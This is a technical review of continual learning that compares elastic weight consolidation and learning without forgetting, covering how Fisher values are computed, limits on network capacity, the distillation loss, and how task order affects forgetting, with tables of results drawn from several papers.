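| Method | One pass | Five passes | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 26.2 ± 4.6 | 60.7 ± 3.8 | 217,000 |
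| EWC | 67.3 ± 4.7 | 76.0 ± 3.2 | 11,100,000 |
| Online EWC | 70.0 ± 3.2 | 79.2 ± 1.9 | 446,000 |

After one pass, EWC scored 41 points above fine-tuning, but its score varied just as much between task orders. Online EWC varied somewhat less. Five orders are too few to measure a standard deviation well, and the measured variation also includes chance differences between runs. Schwarz and colleagues chose the settings that gave the best result after five passes, so other settings could probably raise the scores after one pass.

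The 25-fold difference in storage is avoidable. A sum of quadratic penalties is itself quadratic, so EWC can keep two running totals per weight, one of the Fisher values and one of the Fisher values times the old weights. These totals reproduce all the separate penalties, and their storage doesn't grow with the number of tasks. The versions differ mainly in which tasks they protect most.

The running penalty in online EWC anchors the network only to its latest weights, so if training on a hard task ends in a poor compromise, nothing pulls the network back to the earlier solutions. Schwarz and colleagues tested this on five tasks of scrambled digits, using a small network and deliberately untuned settings. EWC with separate penalties kept higher accuracy on the first task than online EWC did. They conclude that separate penalties favour the earliest tasks and online EWC favours the most recent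 ones. Two papers that report results for "EWC" may therefore have used versions that protect different ends of the task sequence.

### The 2016 experiments and a later replication

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on permuted MNIST, in which every task uses the same handwritten digits but scrambles the pixels in a different fixed pattern. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on three such tasks, with 20 passes through the data for each, and compared three methods. With plain gradient descent, the network forgot the first task as training went on. A uniform penalty, which holds every weight equally, preserved much more of the first task but kept the network from learning the second one well. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and kept high accuracy on the old ones. EWC's advantage over the uniform penalty shows that the Fisher values contribute something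 beyond holding the network still.

A second experiment used a longer sequence of tasks and compared EWC with gradient descent plus dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each experiment, with layers of 400 to 2,000 units. Earlier researchers using dropout had gotten reasonable results on at most two permutations. With EWC, the error grew only modestly as the number of tasks increased.

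Permuted MNIST is of little use for studying task order. The scrambling patterns are random, so all tasks are equally hard and no pair is systematically more similar than another. The benchmark also suits EWC because all tasks share the same ten labels, so the later layers can serve all of them. Kirkpatrick and colleagues measured how far the Fisher values of two tasks overlapped and found that, for strongly scrambled tasks, the network used different weights in the early layers but many of the same weights near the output.

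The other test used Atari video games. Kirkpatrick and colleagues drew ten sets of ten games from a pool of 19 that a separate network could play at human level, and ran each set with four random seeds. The agent played the games in random order and returned to each one several times. Each game contributed at most 1 point, for human-level play, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC the total stayed below 1. With EWC the agents learned to play several games, although they did not match ten separate networks.

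Besides EWC, the agents had a memory of recent play for each game, a few weights specific to each game, and a module that identified which game was on the screen. The penalty protected a game only after 20 million frames of practice. Kirkpatrick and colleagues averaged over the random orders and did not report how the total varied between them.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also checked the Fisher values directly by adding noise to the weights of an agent trained on one game. Noise that mostly spared the weights with high Fisher values did less damage than the same amount of noise spread evenly, so the values do indicate which weights are important. But noise confined to weights that supposedly had no effect did just as much damage as the noise that mostly spared high-Fisher weights. EWC therefore leaves some weights that matter free to change, which they consider probably the main limitation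 of their method.

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the digit experiments in a replication that has the same title as the original paper, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. Networks trained with EWC again forgot less than those trained with plain gradient descent or the uniform penalty, particularly on the first task, but sometimes learned later tasks slightly less well. The replication did not reach the original accuracy, which Loke and colleagues suggest may be due to differences in tuning, architecture or computing budget, or possibly to undisclosed training tricks. They added batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each layer, because the original paper is unclear about whether its networks used it.

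They also found a problem with early stopping, which the original used in its longer comparison. Training on each task stopped once the error on validation data from all tasks so far had risen for more than five steps. In the replication, most tasks then got only about two effective passes through their data, because forgetting raised the error almost at once. Early stopping therefore protects old tasks even without EWC, and it requires data from those tasks, which EWC is supposed to do without. Loke and colleagues therefore ran ten tasks with a fixed ten passes each. On permuted digits, EWC was clearly better only on the first task, and the overall results were similar. On digits rotated in steps of 10 degrees, EWC was noticeably better on both measures. They ran all their sequences in one fixed order.

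### Five ways to compute the Fisher information

The original paper did not explain in detail how it computed the Fisher values, and later implementations differ. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five of them on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each. The table shows each version's average over 30 seeds at its best penalty strength.

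| How the Fisher values are computed | Accuracy (%) | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly, on all training examples | 84.9 | 972 |
| Exactly, on 500 examples | 84.6 | 668 |
| With one label per example, drawn from the model's predictions | 83.8 | 817 |
| With the true label only | 83.3 | 817 |
| With the true label, averaging gradients over 128 examples before squaring | 83.4 | 667 |
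| No EWC | 69.5 | 627 |

Van de Ven recommends the exact calculation, using fewer examples if computing time is short. The exact version's 1.6-point advantage in accuracy over the true-label version is small, though, at less than two standard errors if the runs are independent. On split digits, every version reached about 99% accuracy. Both tests supplied the task identity of each image, and EWC does far worse when the network has to infer the task.

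The differences in the best penalty strength were much larger. On split digits, the version that averages gradients in batches needed a penalty strength orders of magnitude higher than the exact version, because gradients from different examples partly cancel. If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1, the average of the squares is 1 but the square of the average is 0. Averaging 128 unrelated gradients before squaring makes the result about 128 times smaller. Two popular libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, average gradients before squaring them, so a penalty strength copied from a paper that used another version can be far too weak.

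### When the Fisher values vanish

Using only the true label creates a different problem, because the values nearly vanish on examples the network has learned well. If the network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9, the exact average square is 0.09, while the true-label version gives 0.1² = 0.01. At a probability of 0.99, the values are 0.0099 and 0.0001, so the true-label value is 99 times smaller.

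Chaudhry and colleagues defended the true-label version by arguing that a good model's predictions approach the true distribution of labels. This holds for a model that is right 90% of the time when it is 90% confident, because its occasional mistakes bring the average back up to 0.09. But EWC computes the Fisher values on the training data, where a large network may be right every time.

Elastic weight consolidation gives the least protection to the weights that produce the best predictions. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, trace this effect to the gradient of the loss. For each class, the gradient with respect to the network's score is the predicted probability minus the correct answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. As the network becomes confident and correct, these differences approach zero, and so does the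 estimated importance of every weight that contributes to the scores.

Liu and Chang's remedy is to flip the sign of every score when computing the Fisher values. Suppose that, out of ten classes, the correct one has a score of 8 and the others have 0. The squared gradient for the correct class is normally about 0.000009. With the signs flipped, the correct class gets the lowest probability, and its squared gradient is almost 1. They report that this substantially improves EWC on image classification and on models that handle images and text. However, the new values no longer estimate the curvature of the old task's loss, so the penalty loses its Bayesian justification.

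Wiest (2026) proposes a more general correction in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*. Wiest shows that the true-label version penalises, to a first approximation, the squared change in each old example's loss. This weights each example by the squared size of its loss gradient at the output. Examples that the network fits well therefore hardly count, even though later training can still make the network forget them, and corrupted examples with a high loss can dominate. Wiest divides each example's contribution by that squared size so that examples count about equally. With penalty strengths chosen on separate validation data, this change raised accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions of everyday objects, by 2.00 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). Wiest also tested image segmentation, language,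 forecasting and image generation, where versions of the new method matched or beat EWC and outperformed the sign-flipping method.

In extreme cases the penalty is too small to work. Lim and See (2026), in *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging*, trained a network to forecast the ageing of lithium-ion batteries on three manufacturing batches in turn. When they computed the Fisher values after training had converged, the EWC penalty was only about one ten-thousandth of the loss on the data. They instead computed the values at the tenth pass through the data, while the gradients were still large. EWC then finished with 3.3 times the error of joint training. Lim and See did not compare EWC with sequential fine-tuning, so this result does not show whether the penalty reduced forgetting.

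Lim and See's fix addresses a problem that comes from how they estimated the Fisher information. They squared gradients of the actual errors, averaged over small batches, and these shrink as the errors do. For a network trained with squared error to predict numbers, the exact Fisher information does not vanish at convergence, because it depends on how strongly each weight affects the prediction and not on how wrong the prediction is.

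### How a wrong scale makes order matter

Small Fisher values also make EWC more sensitive to task order. The example is again a single weight, with its best value at 0 for task A and 1 for task B, and a curvature of 1 for both. With correct Fisher values and λ = 1, EWC ends at 0.5 in either order. If the estimates are 100 times too small, it ends at 0.99 in the order A, B and at 0.01 in the order B, A, close to the best value for the last task, much as in plain fine-tuning.

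A penalty strength of 100 would fix that, because both estimates are wrong by the same factor. If only task A's estimate were too small, the order A, B would need a penalty strength of 100 and the order B, A a strength of 1. With a strength of 100 in the order B, A, the weight would stay at 0.99 and the network would barely learn task A. This problem could occur in a network that fits some tasks much more closely than others, and a researcher who tunes on a single order would not notice it.

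Schwarz and colleagues found a related problem in games. An agent that almost always chooses the same action in a given situation has larger Fisher values, because a small change in the weights changes its predictions more. EWC therefore protects some tasks more strongly than others for reasons unrelated to their importance. Online EWC rescales each task's Fisher values to a common overall size before adding them, so that tasks are treated equally and weights keep their relative importance within each task. *The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* (2025), an overview, describes this step as a way to correct the arbitrary scale of the Fisher values. It notes that Chaudhry and colleagues, who use a moving average of the values instead, also made the method slightly less sensitive to its settings.

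In the Bayesian derivation, a task with more data or a sharper minimum should get a stronger penalty. Rescaling the penalties to equal size discards that information, but it is a sensible choice if the goal is equal average accuracy on every task and the original scale is unreliable.

### Less room for later tasks

Even accurate Fisher values add up. Each new task stiffens some of the springs, and in a network of fixed size fewer weights remain free. Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *NORACL*, work through a simple case that follows a derivation in the published version of the original EWC paper. A network with M hidden units has to link a series of random patterns to random yes-or-no answers, with one pattern per task. Each task adds 1/M to the Fisher value of every output weight, so after t tasks the total is t/M. Minimising the loss on the next pattern with that penalty gives

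share of the new pattern stored = 1 / (1 + t/M)

With 100 hidden units, the share is 99% after one task, 50% after 100 and 9% after 1,000. Raghunathan and colleagues describe this as a decline in proportion to 1/t, which is accurate once t is much larger than M, but the decline is slower before that.

When t equal tasks make conflicting demands on one weight, joint training also gives each task only a 1/t share, so a shrinking share is not always a fault. Here the loss is real, because 100 hidden units are generally enough to store 100 random patterns exactly when the network trains on all of them together. EWC stores only half of the hundredth pattern because its diagonal penalty resists every change equally, including changes in directions that earlier patterns leave free.

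The experiments in the same paper suggest that network size matters mainly when tasks differ. On ten permuted-digit tasks, networks with two hidden layers trained with EWC reached 41.9% average accuracy with about 13,000 parameters, 56.5% with 26,000 and 73.3% with 55,000. On five tasks that each involved telling apart a different pair of digits, the same three sizes scored between 71% and 73%. Raghunathan and colleagues propose adding units whenever the network runs short of capacity. In a test with 50 permuted-digit tasks, their growing network ended with higher accuracy than a fixed network of the same final size, but reached only about 48%. These runs used a moving average of the Fisher values, while the derivation adds them up. With a moving average the penalty need not keep growing, so the experiments do not test the formula directly.

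Very long task sequences are hard for EWC in language models too. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues taught a model 100 sets of questions and answers in turn. They began with 90 combinations of methods, including online EWC, and dropped the weakest as the sequence grew. No method used on its own remained at the 50-task stage. The search used a single task order.

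EWC can also slow new learning well before a network has learned many tasks. Schwarz and colleagues trained agents on up to five Atari games and then on a new one. The EWC agents reached 55% of the score of a network trained on the new game alone after one earlier game, and 54% after five. Plain fine-tuning reached 117% and 98%, respectively. Almost all of EWC's drop in performance came with the first game it had to protect, whereas the formula for random patterns predicts a gradual decline. EWC has similar trouble learning new robot tasks.

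## How learning without forgetting works

Learning without forgetting (LwF) preserves a network's old outputs while letting its weights change, whereas EWC protects the old weights themselves. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, designed the method for adding new classes to an image classifier whose original training data is no longer available. The old network first processes the new task's images, and its outputs become training targets alongside the new labels.

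Those targets do not have to make sense. Suppose a network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object is about to learn bird species. It gives every bird photograph a small probability of showing a teapot, and LwF trains the network to keep that probability the same.

### The procedure

The network consists of shared layers and a separate output layer for each task. Adding a task takes four steps:

1. Run the new task's training images through the old network and record the probabilities it gives for the old classes.
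2. Add an output layer for the new classes, with random weights.
3. Freeze everything else and train the new layer alone until it converges. Li and Hoiem call this the warm-up.
4. Train all the layers together, on the new labels and the recorded outputs.

LwF repeats these steps for each new task, recording outputs again for all the earlier tasks. It records them from the latest network, so if the first task's outputs drifted while the network learned the second, LwF preserves the drifted outputs from then on.

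LwF trains only slightly slower than fine-tuning because each image passes through the shared layers once for both the old and new tasks. It needs no old images or Fisher values, only the old network's recorded outputs or a temporary copy of that network.

The warm-up mattered more for fine-tuning than for LwF. When Li and Hoiem added bird species to a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, fine-tuning left ImageNet accuracy at 42.5% without a warm-up and 50.9% with one. LwF left it at 53.5% without and 54.7% with, so the warm-up cut LwF's lead from 11.0 points to 3.8. A random output layer probably sends large, arbitrary gradients into the shared layers at first, and LwF already resists some of the damage they cause.

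### The loss and a worked example

In the fourth step, training minimises

L = L_new + λL_old + weight decay

L_new is the usual classification loss on the new labels. λ is the penalty strength, which Li and Hoiem set to 1 in most experiments. L_old is a distillation loss, which is lowest when the network's current outputs match the recorded ones:

L_old = −Σ y′_i log ŷ′_i

The sum runs over the old classes. Here y′_i is the recorded probability of class i and ŷ′_i is the current one, both after softening with a temperature T:

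y′_i = y_i^(1/T) / Σ_j y_j^(1/T)

This is the same as dividing the network's scores by T before converting them to probabilities. Li and Hoiem chose T = 2 after trying several values on held-out data.

Take an old task with two classes and a new image to which the old network gives scores of 2 and 0. The probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. At temperature 2 the scores become 1 and 0, and the softened probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. If the new network gives both classes 0.5, the distillation loss is

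−0.73 log 0.5 − 0.27 log 0.5 = 0.693

The loss cannot reach zero because the targets are uncertain. Its minimum is 0.582, which occurs when the new network reproduces 0.73 and 0.27 exactly, so only 0.111 of the 0.693 comes from the disagreement between the networks. Scores of 5 and 3 would give the same minimum as 2 and 0, since the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores.

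Softening matters more when the old network is confident. With scores of 8, 2 and 0 for three classes, the second class has a probability of 0.2%, so it hardly affects the loss. At temperature 2, its probability rises to 4.7%. The network then has to preserve the ranking of the unlikely classes as well as the top class. Even so, Li and Hoiem found only a slight advantage for distillation over simpler ways of comparing old and new outputs.

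The same λ can give distillation a different strength in different implementations. Softening the outputs with a temperature T also shrinks the gradients, and van de Ven and Tolias compensate by multiplying the distillation loss by T². At T = 2 this makes the loss four times as strong as in Li and Hoiem's version, so λ = 1 in van de Ven and Tolias's version corresponds to λ = 4 in Li and Hoiem's. The balance between old and new tasks also depends on the number of tasks, because Li and Hoiem add a separate distillation loss for each old one. By the tenth task, the total loss has nine distillation terms and one term for the new labels.

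### The original experiments

Li and Hoiem began with AlexNet, an image network from 2012, trained on either ImageNet or Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 classes. They added one smaller task: everyday objects (VOC), bird species (CUB), indoor scenes (Scenes) or handwritten digits (MNIST). Feature extraction, one of their baselines, freezes the old network and trains a small new one on its features, so its old-task score is the same as before any new training.

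Each cell shows the old task's score, then the new task's, both averaged over three runs. Scores are per cent accuracy, except on VOC, where they are mean average precision.

| Old task → new task | LwF | Fine-tuning | Feature extraction | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet → VOC | 56.2 / 76.1 | 55.3 / 75.8 | 57.0 / 75.6 | 56.9 / 75.9 |
| ImageNet → Scenes | 55.9 / 64.5 | 53.9 / 63.7 | 57.1 / 61.2 | 56.4 / 63.9 |
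| ImageNet → CUB | 54.7 / 57.7 | 50.9 / 57.0 | 57.0 / 52.5 | 55.3 / 56.6 |
| ImageNet → MNIST | 49.8 / 99.3 | 47.0 / 99.3 | 57.1 / 98.5 | 57.0 / 99.3 |
| Places365 → VOC | 50.6 / 70.2 | 48.4 / 70.3 | 51.7 / 68.8 | 51.3 / 70.2 |
| Places365 → Scenes | 50.9 / 75.2 | 48.8 / 73.5 | 51.7 / 73.5 | 51.2 / 74.9 |
| Places365 → CUB | 47.9 / 34.8 | 43.3 / 35.8 | 51.7 / 22.5 | 50.2 / 36.3 |

LwF kept more of the old task than fine-tuning in all seven pairs. It also learned the new task better in four of them, which Li and Hoiem had not expected. They suggest that preserving the old outputs helps prevent overfitting to the small new datasets. However, most of these gains are below one point and are based on only three runs.

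Forgetting was mild by later standards. The networks started well trained, learned slowly and had only one small task to add. Adding a bird species task to VGG, a larger network trained on ImageNet, lowered performance on ImageNet by 18.1 points with fine-tuning, 8.2 with LwF and only 0.2 with joint training.

Li and Hoiem also added tasks one at a time. They split VOC into transport, animals and objects, and the indoor scenes into large, medium and small rooms. Performance on the old tasks fell more slowly with LwF than with fine-tuning, but LwF fell behind joint training on the original task as the sequence grew. Li and Hoiem ran each sequence in only one order.

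In *Active Long Term Memory Networks*, from the same year, Furlanello and colleagues used a nearly identical method but reached the opposite conclusion, that a network needs its old data to retain the old task. According to Li and Hoiem, Furlanello's group started with small datasets, moved on to large ones, and saw much heavier forgetting. Li and Hoiem, who went from large to small, attribute the disagreement mainly to the choice of task pairs and partly to their own warm-up. The two papers did not test the same pair in opposite orders, so their results only hint that the direction matters.

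### Longer sequences

LwF later got a reputation for working with two tasks but failing with many. *In Defense of the Learning Without Forgetting for Task Incremental Learning* (Oren and Wolf, 2021) attributes this to the networks researchers used to test it. The paper splits CIFAR-100 into 5, 10 or 20 tasks and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, into 40. The table gives average accuracy for two of these sequences, with mean backward transfer in brackets.

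| Method and network | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | Tiny-ImageNet, 40 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| LwF, AlexNet with dropout | 28.1 (−52.9) | 25.0 (−50.5) |
| LwF, AlexNet without dropout | 67.0 (−2.9) | 66.9 (−2.8) |
| LwF, wide ResNet | 71.2 (−2.9) | 72.6 (−4.5) |
| LwF, wide ResNet, augmented images | 83.7 (−0.6) | 78.6 (−2.1) |
| EWC, AlexNet with dropout | 64.1 (+0.7) | 63.3 (−0.8) |
| EWC, AlexNet with dropout, augmented images | 68.4 (+0.1) | 63.8 (−1.5) |
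| Joint training, wide ResNet, augmented images | 89.9 (+2.3) | 86.7 (+2.2) |

Removing dropout raised LwF's accuracy on the ten CIFAR-100 tasks by 39 points. Oren and Wolf explain that with dropout, each training step constrains only a random part of the network, regardless of which weights the old tasks need. Li and Hoiem had used dropout without a similar loss of accuracy, but only in the upper layers of a pretrained network, whereas Oren and Wolf's AlexNet started from random weights and had dropout throughout.

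Using a wide ResNet, a network with shortcut connections and many units per layer, also helped. So did augmentation, which here means randomly shifting, flipping and recolouring the training images. Oren and Wolf suggest that augmentation makes the inputs of different tasks overlap more, so that the recorded outputs cover more of the old behaviour. Forgetting fell, but augmentation also raised the joint training score by 9.7 points on the same ten tasks, so much of LwF's 12.5-point gain probably comes from learning each task better.

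The comparison with EWC is less one-sided than the 15-point gap in the table suggests. EWC performed poorly on the wide ResNet, so Oren and Wolf ran it on AlexNet, with settings from an earlier paper. On AlexNet without augmentation, LwF led by only about 3 points, and only after they removed dropout for LwF. EWC hardly forgot anything in these runs, so a weaker penalty might have raised its accuracy. The tables don't include sequential fine-tuning.

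In the survey *Class-incremental learning*, Masana, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet on ten CIFAR-100 tasks and chose each penalty strength during the sequence, using only the current task's data. They started with a strong penalty and halved it until the network reached at least 80% of fine-tuning's accuracy on the new task. With the task given at test time, average accuracy after ten tasks was 38.3% for fine-tuning, 56.7% for EWC and 76.6% for LwF. LwF's average had been lower after two tasks, at 72.0%, so it can handle a longer sequence, at least when the tasks come from one dataset.

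The scores depended mostly on knowing the task. When the network had to choose among all 100 classes, the same three methods scored 10.1%, 13.1% and 30.2%. Oren and Wolf's defence of LwF applies only to the easier setting, where the task is known.

### Protection depends on the next task's inputs

LwF trains the network to reproduce its old outputs only on the new task's inputs. This also preserves its outputs on the old task when the two tasks' inputs are similar, but if they are very different, the network can match every recorded output and still forget the old task.

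The distillation loss can stay at its minimum while a model forgets the old task. For example, a model with two weights might score the first of two classes as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the second as always 0. After the old task, the weights are (2, 0), so an old image with inputs (1, 0) scores 2 for the first class, which gives that class a probability of 0.88. The new task's images all have inputs (1, 1) and also score 2. If the weights change to (0, 2), the new images still score 2, so the distillation loss stays at its minimum. But the old image now scores 0, and its probability of being in the first class falls to 0.5.

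EWC would penalize this change. Its Fisher values, computed on the old image, are 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.105 for the first weight and zero for the second, so moving the first weight from 2 to 0 adds 0.21λ to the loss. In a model this small, training on (1, 1) would push both weights equally and would not cause this swap. A network with hidden layers has many more ways to change its outputs on some inputs while preserving them on others.

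The two penalties are more closely related than they look. For small weight changes Δ and a temperature of 1, the distillation loss rises above its minimum by about

½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the Fisher information matrix. Near the old weights, LwF therefore acts like EWC with the full matrix instead of the diagonal, which is an advantage. But F comes from the new inputs instead of the old ones. EWC measures importance in the right place with a crude approximation, and LwF measures it more completely in what may be the wrong place.

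LwF also allows harmless changes that EWC penalises. In most networks, doubling the weights that lead into a hidden unit and halving those that lead out of it leaves every output the same. LwF does not penalise such a change, while EWC adds a penalty for each weight that moves. Li and Hoiem argue, conversely, that many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the outputs. In their experiments, LwF gave better combinations of accuracy on old and new tasks than a uniform penalty on all the shared weights, but they did not test EWC.

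Li and Hoiem's results fit the explanation. In the six pairs of photographic tasks, LwF prevented between 53% and 72% of the drop in old-task performance that fine-tuning caused. It prevented only 28% when the new task was handwritten digits, which they had included because they expected LwF to do badly. Joint training on ImageNet and digits lost just 0.1 points on ImageNet, so one network could do both tasks well. The problem was that digits were poor images for checking ImageNet behaviour.

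Van de Ven and Tolias report a sharper contrast between learning without forgetting and EWC. The table shows average accuracy when the network is told which task each image comes from.

| Tasks | Fine-tuning | LwF | EWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five pairs of digits | 87.2 | 99.6 | 98.6 |
| Ten tasks of scrambled digits | 81.8 | 69.8 | 94.7 |

On unscrambled digits, which resemble each other, LwF did slightly better than EWC. Van de Ven and Tolias suggest that LwF failed on the scrambled digits because the inputs of different tasks were unrelated. The weighting may also have contributed, since by the tenth task the old outputs counted nine times as much as the new labels. Van de Ven and Tolias tuned EWC's penalty strength but not this ratio.

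### What this predicts about task order

In the order A, B, C, LwF tries to preserve the network's outputs for task A on B's inputs and later on C's, and its outputs for B on C's inputs. In any order, the later task in each pair supplies the inputs. If A and B are alike and C is unlike both, the inputs suit the earlier task in one pair and not in the other two. When C comes last, both A and B have to be preserved on C's inputs, which suit neither. They are less likely to be forgotten when C comes first, because the two poorly suited pairs then both affect C.

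Reordering tasks therefore always changes which ones are forgotten most, and it also changes the average forgetting if one task's images cover another's better than the reverse. A broad collection of photographs probably contains images close to most bird pictures, but bird pictures cover little of the broad collection. Training on birds first should then protect the first task better than the reverse order, though a larger second task may also move the weights further. Early damage can also compound, because the outputs recorded before each later task come from the already damaged network, and training then preserves them.

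Similarity between tasks can also increase forgetting. Masana and colleagues built a sequence of 16 tasks by cycling four times through flowers, birds, human actions and aircraft, with new classes each time. They used LwF with a small store of old examples, and the network had to choose among all classes. Forgetting was worse when the new task came from the same dataset as the old one, and performance on the old task recovered slightly when the new one was less similar. New bird images are good inputs for preserving the network's old bird outputs, but the network can also confuse new species with old ones at test time. So in class-incremental learning, the order that best protects old outputs may also cause the most confusion between classes.

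In another sequence, they trained a network on six datasets, ending with human actions, the dataset least related to the rest. Average accuracy fell with most methods, including joint training. It held steady or rose only with EWC and a similar penalty on weights, again with stored examples. This would be expected if dissimilar inputs weaken LwF more than EWC, but the result comes from a single sequence.

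### CIFAR-100 with its classes rearranged

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Learning with Task-Specific Adaptation*, ran LwF on CIFAR-100 with ten tasks of ten classes each. They ordered the classes alphabetically, in a fixed random order that many papers share, and by similarity, using the dataset's 20 broad categories. The first alphabetical task includes apples, babies, beds and bicycles, while a task grouped by similarity might contain five kinds of fish and five aquatic mammals.

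Both forgetting and the loss of accuracy were significantly larger with the grouped classes. The size of the difference is unclear because Wang and colleagues show the results for the three arrangements as curves and give exact scores only for the alphabetical one, where LwF finished at 71.5% and EWC at 50.8%.

Grouping makes the tasks differ more from each other, so the result agrees with the explanation above. But it is not a test of task order. Class order is the sequence in which a dataset's classes arrive. This sequence is split into tasks, so changing it usually changes which classes share a task, while changing the task order only rearranges the same tasks.

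How the classes are grouped also affects how hard each task is. The network was told which task it was facing, so it only had to choose among that task's ten classes. Telling a flatfish from a ray is harder than telling an apple from a bicycle, and a small change to the weights is more likely to flip a close decision. Wang and colleagues do not report results for sequential fine-tuning in the three arrangements. Those results would show how much of the extra forgetting any method would suffer.

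Randomly reordering the classes seems to matter much less. Oren and Wolf shuffled the classes before each of their five runs, and the standard deviation of LwF's accuracy in their best setting was between 0.4 and 0.8 points. Random tasks all contain a similar mixture of images, so shuffling the classes hardly changes how well the images in one task represent those in another. A small standard deviation over random class orders is therefore weak evidence about orders in which related data arrives together.

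Masana and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of order. They sorted the same 20 categories from easiest to hardest and reversed the list, which should keep the same categories together in each task. LwF's final accuracy varied considerably between class orders, and was well below its random-order accuracy for some of the grouped orders. Accuracy varied less for the two methods that stored old examples. These results also appear only in a graph, with error bars from six runs. De Lange and colleagues kept whole categories of the nature-photo collection iNaturalist as tasks and changed only their order.

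### Fake-audio detection in two orders

*What Affects the Performance of Fake Audio Detection?* (Xiao and Vu, 2026) also kept the tasks fixed. Each of its 19 tasks was to tell genuine speech from recordings made by one particular speech generator. Each task had 1,000 fake recordings and roughly 2,400 genuine ones. All the networks had first trained on an older collection of fake speech.

The first order was random. The second grouped the generators by training data, so ten generators trained on the LJSpeech collection came in places 7 to 16. Xiao and Vu had already found that fakes from generators with the same training data resemble each other. After at most two of these ten tasks, most detectors had an error rate near zero on the rest.

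The second order should therefore suit LwF, because consecutive tasks have similar inputs for most of the sequence. The three detectors did not agree:

| Detector | Order with the higher average error under LwF |
|---|---|
| LCNN, a small convolutional network | Grouped |
| ResNet, a medium-sized convolutional network | Random |
| wav2vec2AASIST, a large network with pretrained speech features | Neither stood out |

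With the large network, the average error fell almost continuously over the ten LJSpeech tasks in the grouped order. Xiao and Vu plot the error rates but don't list them, so the exact difference between the orders can't be calculated from their paper. They think changing the order could make LwF's results much worse on the two smaller networks. Replay was generally the best and steadiest method in both orders.

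Similarity between neighbouring tasks can explain the ResNet result and the large network's steady improvement, but LCNN showed the opposite of what this explanation implies. Xiao and Vu suggest, but did not directly test, that small networks rely on shortcuts, such as a flaw peculiar to one generator, and that matching the old outputs then has unpredictable effects. The large network also had pretrained features and took raw audio as input, so the comparison cannot show whether these or its size made it steadier. Xiao and Vu report no repeat runs and compared only two orders, so the reversal between the two small networks could be due to chance.

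The task is awkward for LwF because the network uses the same two labels, genuine and fake, for every generator. Suppose the old network gives a recording from a new generator an 88% probability of being genuine. The new label is fake, but the distillation loss pushes the network towards its earlier mistake. With Li and Hoiem's loss and λ = 1, the total loss for that recording is lowest when the network gives it an 80% probability of being fake. With the extra factor of T², that probability falls to 52%, barely enough to detect it. How often this conflict arises depends on the task order, because the order determines which generators the network has already learned to detect when a new one arrives.

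## Image classification in three task orders

De Lange and colleagues ran EWC, LwF and sequential fine-tuning on the same ten image tasks in three orders. EWC's average accuracy differed by more than 8 points between two of the orders. The researchers concluded that the effect of task order seems insignificant, which fits the best methods in their survey much better than it fits EWC.

### The tasks and the orders

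The images came from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. De Lange and colleagues divided the classes at random into ten tasks of 20, with 8,000 training images per task. Each task had its own output layer and the network received each test image's task identity, so random guessing would score 5%.

They trained four networks from random weights. The small one had 0.6 million weights, the base one 3.5 million and the wide one 9 million. The deep one had 6.6 million, in 20 convolutional layers instead of 6. For EWC and LwF, they set the penalty strength during the sequence with the halving procedure Masana and colleagues used.

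The first order was random. For the other two, De Lange and colleagues ranked the tasks by the four networks' accuracy on held-out images, then trained from easy to hard and from hard to easy. They expected easy tasks to help most at the start, as in curriculum learning, which begins with simple material.

The tasks were too similar in difficulty for a strong test of that idea. With fine-tuning, the base network's validation accuracy just after learning a task ranged only from 43% to 54%. The random order also happened to begin with the easiest task, as the easy-to-hard order does.

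The table gives the base network's average accuracy in per cent, with average forgetting in brackets. Joint training reached 55.70%.

| Method | Random | Easy to hard | Hard to easy | Order spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 21.30 (26.90) | 23.26 (24.85) | 21.17 (22.73) | 2.09 |
| EWC | 42.43 (7.51) | 34.09 (13.25) | 41.83 (1.51) | 8.34 |
| LwF | 41.91 (3.08) | 43.46 (2.53) | 41.58 (1.40) | 1.88 |

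Both methods beat fine-tuning in every order. LwF's advantage ranged from 20.2 to 20.6 points. EWC's was about 21 points in two orders but only 10.8 in the easy-to-hard order.

The gap between the two methods also depends on the task order. EWC led LwF by 0.5 points in the random order and 0.3 points in the hard-to-easy order, which are practically ties, but trailed by 9.4 points in the easy-to-hard order. A comparison using only one order could therefore have shown the methods to be about equal or LwF to be much better, depending on the order chosen.

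EWC also reached its two good scores, in the random and hard-to-easy orders, in different ways. Adding back the forgetting, with the formula from the first section, gives EWC's approximate accuracy when it learned each task. This was about 49% in the random order, 46% in the easy-to-hard order and 43% in the hard-to-easy order. The network learned the tasks less well in the hard-to-easy order than in the random order, but it also forgot less, keeping almost everything. It forgot the most in the easy-to-hard order, which accounts for most of the gap between that order and the random one.

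Differences in penalty strength may partly explain why EWC's results vary across task orders. The tuning procedure lowers the strength when a new task proves hard to learn and carries the lower value forward, so the strength used on later tasks can depend on the order. A strong penalty would produce low learning and low forgetting, and a weak one would produce high forgetting. If penalty strength is a cause, part of the variation comes from the tuning procedure rather than the penalty itself.

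### The other networks

| Network and method | Random | Easy to hard | Hard to easy | Order spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fine-tuning | 16.25 (34.84) | 16.06 (35.40) | 18.62 (28.68) | 2.56 |
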